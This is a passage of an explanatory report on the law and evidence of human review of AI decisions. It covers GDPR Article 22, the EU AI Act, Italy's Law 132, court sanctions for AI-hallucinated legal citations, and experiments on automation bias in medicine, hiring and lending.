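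The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not publish a rate of token review or formally find that any of them had broken the law. Still, its evidence is a useful check on what organisations report about themselves. In a government survey of AI adopters cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% said they check automated outputs and 2% reported no oversight. The managers in the recruitment study would probably have given similar answers. In official figures, 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data report automated decision-making. The ICO suspects this figure is low partly because many organisations label their systems "decision support".

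The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has chosen automated recruitment as the subject of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks the British rules are too weak. Its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), warns that people often don't know that AI is affecting them. That matters for Article 22C, since a candidate who believes a manager read her answers has no reason to ask whether one did. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, reports that the committee wants organisations to state when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people and to explain what they use it for.

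The committee holds that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" is not enough for human review. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick is a government scientific adviser but was writing in a personal capacity. The government had two months to answer the committee, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed without any commitments.

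### Officials who sign what the machine recommends

British public bodies may have a further duty that does not depend on Article 22A. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that an older rule of public law protects the people Article 22C leaves out, those whose cases a human meaningfully considered but where AI materially influenced the outcome.

The rule comes from a dispute about grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective schools, but the education secretary ordered it to abolish them as planned. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and he doubted that the council could select pupils in time. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The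 education secretary had not, because he never established whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers' help.

Huq applies this to an official who receives a risk score. If she relies on it substantially, she needs to know more than the facts of the case. The authority should also have found out whether the system is suitable and reliable for this kind of decision, and the more it relies on the system, the more it should ask. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* says that councils may struggle to show that they decided lawfully if they can't explain where key data came from or how good it is.

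This is a good argument. A conscientious official can spend an hour on a file and still be misled by a score that nobody ever validated, and tests of human involvement miss this. But the duty is easy to satisfy. Courts let the authority decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Huq cites the public lawyer Paul Craig, who doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq himself thinks it can adapt, because information about a system becomes central once an authority relies on it, but the cases he cites did not involve AI, so judges would have to take that step. An authority might also meet the duty with one careful evaluation of the system, after which its officials could go back to four-second clicks. And the duty binds only public authorities, so it would not help anyone refused by a private bank.

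### What the tests have in common

California has written the most concrete definition. Its privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, without this kind of involvement have until 1 January 2027 to start giving people advance notice, an explanation on request and, in general, a way to opt out or appeal to a human.

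California's wording is unusual because it requires a person to actually review and analyse the output. An employee who has the training, the file and the override button but does not use them fails the legal test. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires that a reviewer be able to question an output, and the British statute leaves "meaningful" almost undefined.

The tests overlap more than their wording suggests:

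| What the reviewer needs | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | ICO | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All relevant factors, including those the algorithm ignores | The candidate's answers and other material, such as a CV, as well as the score | The output and any other relevant information |
| Competence | A listed factor, supported by training | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks (draft guidance) | Knowing how to interpret and use the output |
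| Authority | A listed factor | Power and discretion to alter the decision before it applies | Power to make or change the decision |
| Time | Workload and timing are listed factors | No minimum, though high volumes raised concern | Not mentioned |
| Independence | A warning that the organisation's interests may hinder review | No penalty for overriding (2019 guidance) | Not mentioned |

Regulators agree most about information, competence and authority, which an organisation can supply through software, courses and job descriptions. They give much less guidance on time and independence. Yet the hiring manager in the ICO's case study had the answers on her screen, the training and the power to decide. She probably lacked time, or a reason to spend it on people the software had already marked red. None of these regulators has set a minimum review time, and a universal one would make little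 sense, since some refusals are obvious and others take an hour. But without any benchmark, an employer can give a manager 400 applications in a day and still point to her authority to reject each score.

Independence is harder still to define. The committee's ideal reviewer forms a view that is not simply a product of the output, but in most workplaces she sees the score first. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), the philosopher Kevin Baum and the legal scholar Johann Laux ask whether a person could have reached the same judgment by independent means. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the case file could, but someone whose sense of a risky case comes from years of watching the same system's predictions might not be able to, even when she overrides the system.

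### Would a supervisor protect people better?

Baum and Laux also question whether Article 22 requires the right kind of human involvement. They compare a human in the loop, like the loan officer who must approve each refusal, to a gate, and a human on the loop, who steps in only when necessary, to a switch. They argue that the wording of Article 22 requires only a gate, and that perfunctory approval is enough to satisfy it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, which they read as requiring a switch and someone with the preparation and capacity to use it. A well-prepared person who steps in only when necessary may therefore protect people better than one who approves every decision automatically.

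A loan officer who sees one file at a time may never notice that the system marks applicants down for parental leave, since each refusal looks plausible by itself. A supervisor who compares several hundred files could spot the pattern and have the system corrected for everyone. She also doesn't have to click through 200 files a day, which leaves her more attention for the cases that look wrong.

But this comparison favours Article 14, because Baum and Laux set a good version of it against the bare wording of Article 22, which regulators and courts stopped relying on years ago. Under the authorities' reading of Article 22, a perfunctory gate is not enough, and after SCHUFA even a diligent one may not be if the score effectively decides the outcome. The AI Act also includes gates, such as the two people who must confirm a face match and the decision-makers covered by its provision on automation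 bias.

The two articles also protect people in different ways. Article 22 gives individuals a right and already applies to every organisation that makes such decisions with personal data, whereas Article 14 imposes a design duty on providers of high-risk systems and will not apply to lending before December 2027. A supervisor who finds the parental leave error in a monthly audit will help next month's applicants, but not the woman refused last week unless somebody reopens her file. Baum and Laux accept that oversight after a decision has been made can change only later ones.

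The stronger conclusion is that a bank needs both a gate and an overseer, preferably two different people. Its loan officer is a gate under Article 22, and from 2027 the bank may well appoint her as its overseer under the AI Act too, because she already uses the system. She would then be supervising a process that includes her own decisions. Baum and Laux recognise this conflict and suggest having a structurally independent colleague look for patterns across many decisions, but neither Article 22 nor the AI Act's article on oversight requires the bank to hire one.

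## Can professionals be made to check what AI tells them?

A loan officer who approves an AI-recommended refusal without reading it does not herself breach the EU AI Act. Italy's Law 132, in force since 10 October 2025, comes closer to regulating the person who uses the AI. The government's explanatory report on the law states that human critical thinking must always prevail over the use of AI tools, at least in the professions. This almost amounts to ordering professionals to think critically, which raises the question of how anyone could prove that a professional had failed to do so.

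### What "prevail" means

Article 13 covers the "intellectual professions", an Italian legal category that includes lawyers, accountants, engineers and architects. They may use AI only for instrumental and support activities, and the intellectual work the client is paying for must predominate. They must also tell the client which AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language.

*Legge n. 132/2025. Intelligenza artificiale nelle professioni solo di supporto* (2025), a commentary from the Italian tax publication Finanza e Fisco, infers from the explanatory report that the law's requirement concerns the quality of the service, not the quantity of human work. On that reading, an accountant who spends ten minutes on a tax opinion drafted entirely by software complies if she tests the reasoning and makes the conclusion her own. A colleague who types every word himself but takes the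 central conclusion from a chatbot without examining it would be in breach.

This is the sensible interpretation. A quantity test would penalise professionals for saving time, and they could pass it by padding their work. But this interpretation makes the duty harder to enforce, because judgement, unlike hours and pages, mostly leaves no record.

Some evidence could still show a breach. A disciplinary panel might obtain the accountant's chat history and drafts, find that her final opinion matches the chatbot's output word for word, and ask her to explain the opinion. If she can't, the panel could reasonably infer that her thinking did not prevail. Matching text alone is weak evidence, since a careful accountant might have read the draft closely and found nothing to correct. Clients rarely see chat histories. They are more likely to complain after a serious mistake, and then an ordinary negligence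 claim will often be enough, with no need to decide whose thinking prevailed.

The duty to inform the client is the easiest part of Article 13 to enforce, because the only question is whether the accountant told the client about the software. Meo (2025), in *Intelligenza Artificiale*, a newsletter article for engineers and architects, presents the new regime as one of disclosure obligations and new rules of professional conduct. However, a professional can satisfy the duty to inform with a standard paragraph in the engagement letter, whether or not she reads what the software produces.

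Article 13 sets no penalty for either breach, so enforcement depends on contract law and professional discipline. Italy's civil code already required professionals to carry out their work personally, and allowed them to use assistants only under their own direction and responsibility. Article 13 more or less extends this rule to software. A client can sue for breach of contract, and a professional order can impose sanctions that range from a warning to striking off. But a client who received a correct opinion that nobody had checked has lost nothing and has little reason to complain.

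### Doctors, employers, officials and judges

Law 132 has separate articles for four other fields. The text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale varies a good deal in how much it reserves for a person:

| Field | What a person must decide | What others must be able to know | Likely consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions (Art. 13) | The intellectual work must prevail | Which AI systems the professional uses | Discipline, contract claims |
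| Medicine (Art. 7) | Prevention, diagnosis and treatment | That AI is in use | Discipline, negligence claims |
| Work (Art. 11) | Nothing specific | That the employer uses AI | Ordinary employment law, plus the 2026 decree |
| Public administration (Art. 14) | Administrative decisions | How the AI works and where officials used it | Annulment of the decision, officials' liability |
| Courts (Art. 15) | Law, facts, evidence and rulings | Not mentioned | Appeal, judicial discipline |

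The consequences in the last column come from general Italian law or, for employment, from a later decree. None of the five articles contains its own sanction. Law 132 does make it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes, so its drafters were willing to punish some uses of AI, but they did not make it a crime to approve a recommendation without reading it.

Article 15 is the most exact. It reserves for the judge every decision on how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what to order. A judge who read only an AI summary of the witness statements would arguably have let software assess the evidence. Italian judges must also give written reasons, which an appeal court can examine, so they leave more evidence of their thinking than a loan officer does with a click. But those reasons are now weaker evidence because software can draft them too.

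For doctors, the law provides for a national AI platform that will offer non-binding suggestions ("suggerimenti non vincolanti"), with the decision always left to the medical profession. In a circular on the law, Italy's federation of doctors' professional orders, FNOMCeO (2025), also notes that patients have the right to be informed that AI is in use. That right might prompt a patient to ask questions, but it does not entitle her to know whether the doctor examined a scan before agreeing with the software.

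Under Article 14, which has the harshest wording, the official "resta l'unica responsabile" (remains the only one responsible) for decisions and procedures in which the administration used AI. Public bodies must adopt technical, organisational and training measures, but using their existing staff and money. An Italian office as overstretched as Poland's employment offices could therefore leave its officials solely responsible for recommendations they had no time to check.

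### What the 2026 decree added

The government implemented much of the law through Legislative Decree 179/2026, in force since 23 October. According to *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, an overview on the legal site Studio Cataldi, Article 3 of the decree restates the anthropocentric principle, and later articles divide supervision among several authorities. The national cybersecurity agency has the general role, while the Bank of Italy and two other financial regulators cover high-risk systems in their sectors. These authorities enforce the EU AI Act and can impose its fines, but those fines do not supply the missing penalty for an accountant who breaches Article 13 of the Italian law.

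The decree's most important addition concerns employment. Zazoom's news summary *L’intelligenza artificiale non può decidere chi assumere sanzionare o licenziare* (2026) reports that AI may not decide whom to hire, discipline or dismiss. The draft the government sent to parliament in July, Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), bars employers from basing these decisions exclusively on automated processing and requires a person with the necessary powers to take the final decision. Under the draft, a dismissal that breaks this rule is void, which in Italian employment law generally means reinstatement with back pay.

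That is a real sanction that an employer would notice, but it has two weaknesses. First, the draft's explanatory report describes a person who *can* re-examine the basis of the system's assessment and depart from its result, so a manager who has this power and never uses it may satisfy the wording. A dismissed worker would have to persuade a court that this manager's signature does not count, much as in the disputes over Article 22 of the GDPR. Second, the draft voids only dismissals, so an applicant whom a manager rejects without reading the application gets no comparable remedy.

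The explanatory report also links the duty to give reasons to departing from the system's result, so a manager who disagrees has to write a justification, while one who agrees apparently does not, at least at that stage. This gives managers an incentive to agree with the system when they should be encouraged to question it. Workers can later ask for an intelligible explanation, including the AI's role and the main parameters, but a busy manager will still find it easier to agree.

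For professionals, the decree relies mainly on training and fees. Professional bodies have six months to make AI courses compulsory in their continuing education rules, according to professione Architetto's *IA, cosa cambia per i professionisti con il Dlgs* (2026). The draft required a minimum number of hours and listed the anthropocentric principle among the topics. Like the AI literacy duty in the EU Act, this training requirement is easy to verify by attendance, but attendance is weak evidence of how professionals handle AI recommendations.

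The change to fees is more original, since few laws on human oversight pay professionals for the time that checking takes. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, l’impatto sui compensi professionali degli avvocati* (2026) reports that ministries must update the parameters for fair professional fees within twelve months, taking account of the risk class of the AI used. According to the July draft, higher-risk systems demand more skill, verification and responsibility from the professional, which can justify higher pay. However, the adjustment depends on which system the professional uses, so a lawyer could earn the increase without checking anything.

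In June the government also sent parliament a draft decree on police use of AI and on criminal and civil liability (Senato della Repubblica, 2026). Liability rules could matter more to a negligent professional than more training.

### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Courts already punish individuals for not checking what AI tells them, and rarely need a new law to do so. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York, and his lawyers filed a brief that relied on precedents invented by ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists ten fabricated cases in *Mata*. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer of yes.

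On 22 June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools. He relied on a long-standing rule that makes lawyers responsible for what they sign, and he faulted them for standing by the cases after the court had questioned their existence.

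Detection was easy because a citation refers to a public record. The opposing lawyers looked for the cases, had a strong incentive to report that they could not find them, and did so before a judge who could immediately impose a penalty. Nobody had to reconstruct how carefully the passenger's lawyers had read the brief, because they could not have read precedents that did not exist.

England's leading ruling is the High Court's June 2025 decision in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which it decided together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless client. She denied that she had used AI improperly, but the court considered her conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings. It chose not to start them, partly because of her inexperience, and referred her to her regulator.

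In the other case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI tools, and the court also referred the solicitor to his regulator. It told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to prevent this, and warned that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had. The ruling therefore covers institutions as well as individuals, which Article 13 of the Italian law does not.

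Italian courts have been less consistent. In March 2025 a court in Florence considered a filing that cited non-existent rulings, which the lawyer's colleague had obtained from ChatGPT. The court refused to award damages to the other side, which had shown no harm, and accepted that the citations were only meant to reinforce an existing argument. In September a Turin court ordered a claimant to pay modest sums over an AI-assisted filing full of abstract and mostly irrelevant citations. In October an administrative court in Milan sent its judgment to the local bar for possible discipline, holding that whoever signs a filing is responsible for it, even if an assistant or an AI tool helped write it.

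The Florence and Turin rulings came before Law 132 took effect, so neither applied Article 13. The Turin ruling is more interesting because the judge had to read the filing and assess its relevance, which could not be done by searching for a case number. However, the client had to pay in that case, rather than the lawyer.

The number of cases has grown quickly. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, said its data on the American cases "became outdated almost immediately". Charlotin's database held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI (2026). Between those dates, the database grew by an average of about five cases a day.

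Courts most often respond with a warning, a costs order or a fine of up to a few thousand dollars. Some strike out the filing or refer the lawyer to a professional body, and a few impose harsher penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

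The figures in the database can't establish that punishment is ineffective. Far more lawyers use AI than in 2023, and judges and opponents now know what to look for, so the count could rise even if the average lawyer had become more careful. The database also includes people who represent themselves, whom no bar can discipline. And it covers only decisions in which a court addressed the problem, so it leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed or that a lawyer quietly withdrew.

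Professionals still have a duty to check the output of better tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research systems, even though these systems retrieve real documents before answering. Newer systems may do better. The library also describes a new rule in one US state that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

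That wording covers two very different checks. The first is whether a case exists, which a lawyer can confirm in seconds, or leave to software such as the automated reference checker Charlotin has built. The second is whether she has cited the case accurately and whether it is the right one for her client, which requires her to read it and think. Courts are strictest about the first check, although it requires less judgement. A lawyer who runs every citation through a checker and then files an argument she has never considered will probably escape sanction, even though the Italian explanatory report was written with this kind of professional in mind.

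### Doctors and loan officers

The threat of discipline works less well where errors are harder to trace. Suppose software marks a mammogram as normal, and a radiologist agrees after a glance. A year later, the patient learns that she has cancer. Other specialists can review the stored image, but they now know the outcome and may disagree about whether the tumour was visible. The late diagnosis shows that the radiologist was wrong, but careful radiologists also miss some cancers, so it doesn't show whether she checked the image.

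Her professional order could still discipline her, and the patient could sue. The order and the court would probably both ask whether a competent radiologist would have caught the tumour. That is a reasonable test of medical care, but a poor way to tell whether she let the software decide. If the tumour was too faint for most radiologists to see, she may escape any penalty for skipping the review. And when the software is right, her glance harms nobody and is unlikely to be discovered.

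The loan officer's mistakes are harder still to discover. If the bank wrongly refuses an applicant, nobody learns whether she would have repaid the loan. Some errors, like invented citations, can be exposed by checking records. If the system counted a year of parental leave as a year without work, anyone who compared the score's inputs with the applicant's employment records could show the mistake. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer is paid to make this kind of check and will tell the judge about any errors. But a refused applicant usually sees neither the inputs nor the officer's notes, and the bank, which has both, gains little from checking them.

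The loan officer belongs to no professional order, so she isn't subject to professional discipline. She is also the bank's employee and has no contract of her own with the applicant, so Article 13 does not seem to apply to her. The Bank of Italy supervises the bank's use of credit-scoring AI but has no role in disciplining an employee who accepts a recommendation carelessly. Only her employer can do that, and an employer that measures her by the number of files she closes is more likely to reprimand her for taking time to read them than for failing to check the AI.

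## Do people catch AI's mistakes?

A professional body that disciplines someone for not checking AI's output assumes that a check would have found the error. That assumption is safe for invented legal precedents, which anyone can look up, but less safe for a faint tumour or a credit score. Researchers have tested it by giving people AI advice, some of it wrong, and counting how often they notice the errors.

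Reviewers can make two opposite errors. One is over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice, as when a loan officer agrees with the bank's system after it wrongly recommends a refusal. The other is under-reliance, or rejecting right advice, as when she grants a loan that the system rightly recommended refusing. Automation bias leads to over-reliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, uses a definition of automation bias that covers both commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

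To show whether review helps, an experiment has to count both the wrong recommendations that reviewers accept and the correct ones they reject. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would never show automation bias, but she would be no use to the bank or its applicants.

### Mammograms and knee scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

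Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports a similar gap in another experiment, in which physicians' accuracy was 85% to 93% with correct advice and 24% to 26% with incorrect advice, depending on how the advice was explained.

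The mammography figures compare radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. The figures don't measure the damage done by bad advice, because the radiologists did not also read the images without any suggestion, and nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. Still, a gap of 60 percentage points would be hard to attribute to difficult images.

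A second experiment from 2023 did include unaided reading, and its results are much more encouraging. Researchers at a Beijing hospital had 40 clinicians examine 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with a real AI system and once without, two weeks apart. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. In 45.5% of the remaining errors, the clinician had been right alone but changed to the AI's wrong answer, which the researchers attributed to automation bias.

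That percentage is a share of a small number of errors. The clinicians made 8,000 diagnoses with the AI and got 290 wrong, 132 of them because the AI had misled them. It had corrected them 833 times. If the AI had eliminated every other kind of error, automation bias would have accounted for 100% of the mistakes, even though the clinicians would have been more accurate still.

The study's breakdown implies that the AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and that the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of those. They went wrong despite correct advice less than 1% of the time. Clinicians using the AI did better than either the AI or the clinicians alone.

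Several differences might explain why these clinicians did so much better than the radiologists. They saw how confident the AI was in each diagnosis, and the researchers had shown them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely. Even so, they did worse with the AI than without it on some scans where its output was neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. When the researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, all denied that the AI had misled them. An employer that surveys its staff about automation bias should therefore expect reassuring answers whether or not the bias exists.

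### Is the pair better than its stronger half?

Results vary so much between experiments that a meta-analysis gives a better idea of what is typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared the human-AI pair with the human alone, and with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone.

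The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within the groups. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Human-AI pairs beat humans alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better partner alone by 0.23, so on the measures studied, it would have been better on average to let that partner do the whole task.

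The losses were in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does. The average for these tasks was -0.27. For tasks where people create something, such as writing, the average was a gain of 0.19, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Which partner was stronger mattered more. When the human did better alone, the pair beat both partners by 0.46 on average, but when the AI did better alone, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

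Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, and it adds to the difficulty Bainbridge saw in asking operators to check a machine that outperforms them, because that is when they are worst at correcting it.

These experiments can fairly be criticised for giving people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most studies overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results. Explanations from the AI were associated with human–AI pairs outperforming both the person and the AI alone when participants also got feedback, and with performance losses when they did not.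 The paper describes its finding on feedback as tentative. The finding is also less reassuring for lending, because loan officers get no such feedback on the applicants they refuse.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern when they pooled 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images. Human-AI pairs beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of these experiments also tested the AI alone.

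The newer analysis also weakens the most hopeful finding of the older one. Among experiments that tested the AI alone, pairs clearly outperformed humans where the AI was the stronger partner, but adding the AI brought no comparable gain where the human was stronger. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement that pairs usually do worse than the better partner alone is fairly strong evidence.

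### Do reviewers correct discrimination?

Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether human oversight protects people's fundamental rights, which is one of the main legal reasons for having it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this protection directly. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

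First, 528 members of the public acted as the applicants. They did sums for five minutes to test their work performance, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" one ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from the fair AI, the generic AI or neither. The researchers told those advised by the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

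The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. In a summary of the study, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it".

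Yet these people often went against the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. They rejected much useful advice but still took on the AI's discrimination through the advice they accepted. A regulator who looked only at how often they disagreed with the AI would have thought their oversight was vigorous.

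The German and Italian professionals also preferred applicants of their own nationality, and this preference influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

The payment scheme makes the result harder to interpret. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one in the researchers' own tests, so a participant who cared about money had a reason to accept its discrimination. This limits what the study can show about whether people notice discrimination, but it is a fairly realistic model of a bank, since banks also reward staff for loans that get repaid. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards put their company's interests before their own view of fairness where the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Better training in how the system works would not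 resolve that conflict.

### Experiments with language models

Checking a language model's answer differs from checking a score, because the answer can include reasons and the reviewer can often challenge them in follow-up prompts. In medicine, this has so far helped less than one might expect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily have been chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

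The physicians therefore gained almost nothing from access to a model that diagnosed better than they did. The researchers suggested that some physicians dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, which would be under-reliance, but they did not test this. Poor prompting could also explain the small gain. The study also used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and tested physicians on six written cases rather than in a clinic.

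Another trial that Sánchez reviews found the opposite error. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Half could consult suggestions from an unmodified model, while the other half got suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but not whether the training helped, since every participant had taken the course.

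Four of these experiments measured the person, the AI and the pair on the same task, and they show how widely results differ:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Finding torn knee ligaments | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Diagnosing written cases (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

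Human-AI pairs usually do worse than the AI alone when the AI is stronger, but the pairs reading knee scans did not. The people and the AI were close in ability on the knee scans, whereas the AI was 18 points ahead on the hotel reviews and the written cases.

Outside medicine, the most favourable recent evidence comes from Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o's help raised this by about 24 percentage points and Llama's by about 16, even though Llama alone scored only 39%.

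People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they can't simply have been copying it. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 9% of cases with GPT-4o and 12% with Llama, but they switched from wrong to right two or three times as often.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment with 1,621 people, who got a recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. The two datasets differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so the comparison doesn't prove that conversation made the difference. But a loan officer who sees a score, a short explanation and an "approve" button can't reply to the AI either, and neither can most of the reviewers the law provides for.

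Review has also helped in large trials of image-reading AI. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with 44% less reading work. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common, which suggests that radiologists with AI didn't miss more of the cancers that standard reading would have caught.

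MASAI provides better evidence than any of the laboratory experiments because it studied real patients in real screening. But it tested a whole screening process, and did not measure how often radiologists corrected the AI or how the AI would have done without them. It therefore shows that a process with people in it can work well, but not how much their review contributed.

### Why people follow wrong advice

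The simplest explanation for over-reliance is that trusting the system is usually sensible. Suppose the bank's system is right about 95% of applicants and the loan officer, working alone, is right about 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the system will be right in about 83% of the cases where they disagree. An officer who knows only these figures should defer to the system every time, which would make her as accurate as the system but mean that she catches none of its mistakes.

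To do better, she needs to know which disagreements to insist on, and that usually means checking something specific, such as the applicant's employment record. Checking takes time, and 19 times out of 20 she will find that the system was right. After a few weeks, skipping the check might look like experience rather than negligence. The mammography experiment reproduced a short version of this process by starting with ten correct suggestions.

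A heavy workload makes skipping checks more attractive. In the knee study, clinicians spent an average of 14 seconds on a scan without AI and 9.4 seconds with it. Saving time is partly the point of using AI, and accuracy still rose. But *Check the box!*, an experiment on selecting job applicants, found that how intensively people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, covers a study in which systematically biased predictions cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Explanations of those predictions did not significantly help. An accompanying editorial warned that the time pressure many clinicians face would probably compound such errors.

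The system's answer also changes what people look at. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This is a clear case of omission error, since the AI had flagged nothing and the readers looked less, rather than weighing its opinion and being persuaded.

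A score on a loan file could work in the same way. The EDPS points out that a system's output can frame the options a person considers, so the officer may start by asking whether there is any reason to overturn the refusal. If she had read the file first, she might have asked whether the applicant could repay. This influence is not unique to AI. Sánchez notes that identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. And if the GPT-4 researchers are right about first impressions, a doctor who forms an opinion before consulting the AI may cling to that opinion instead.

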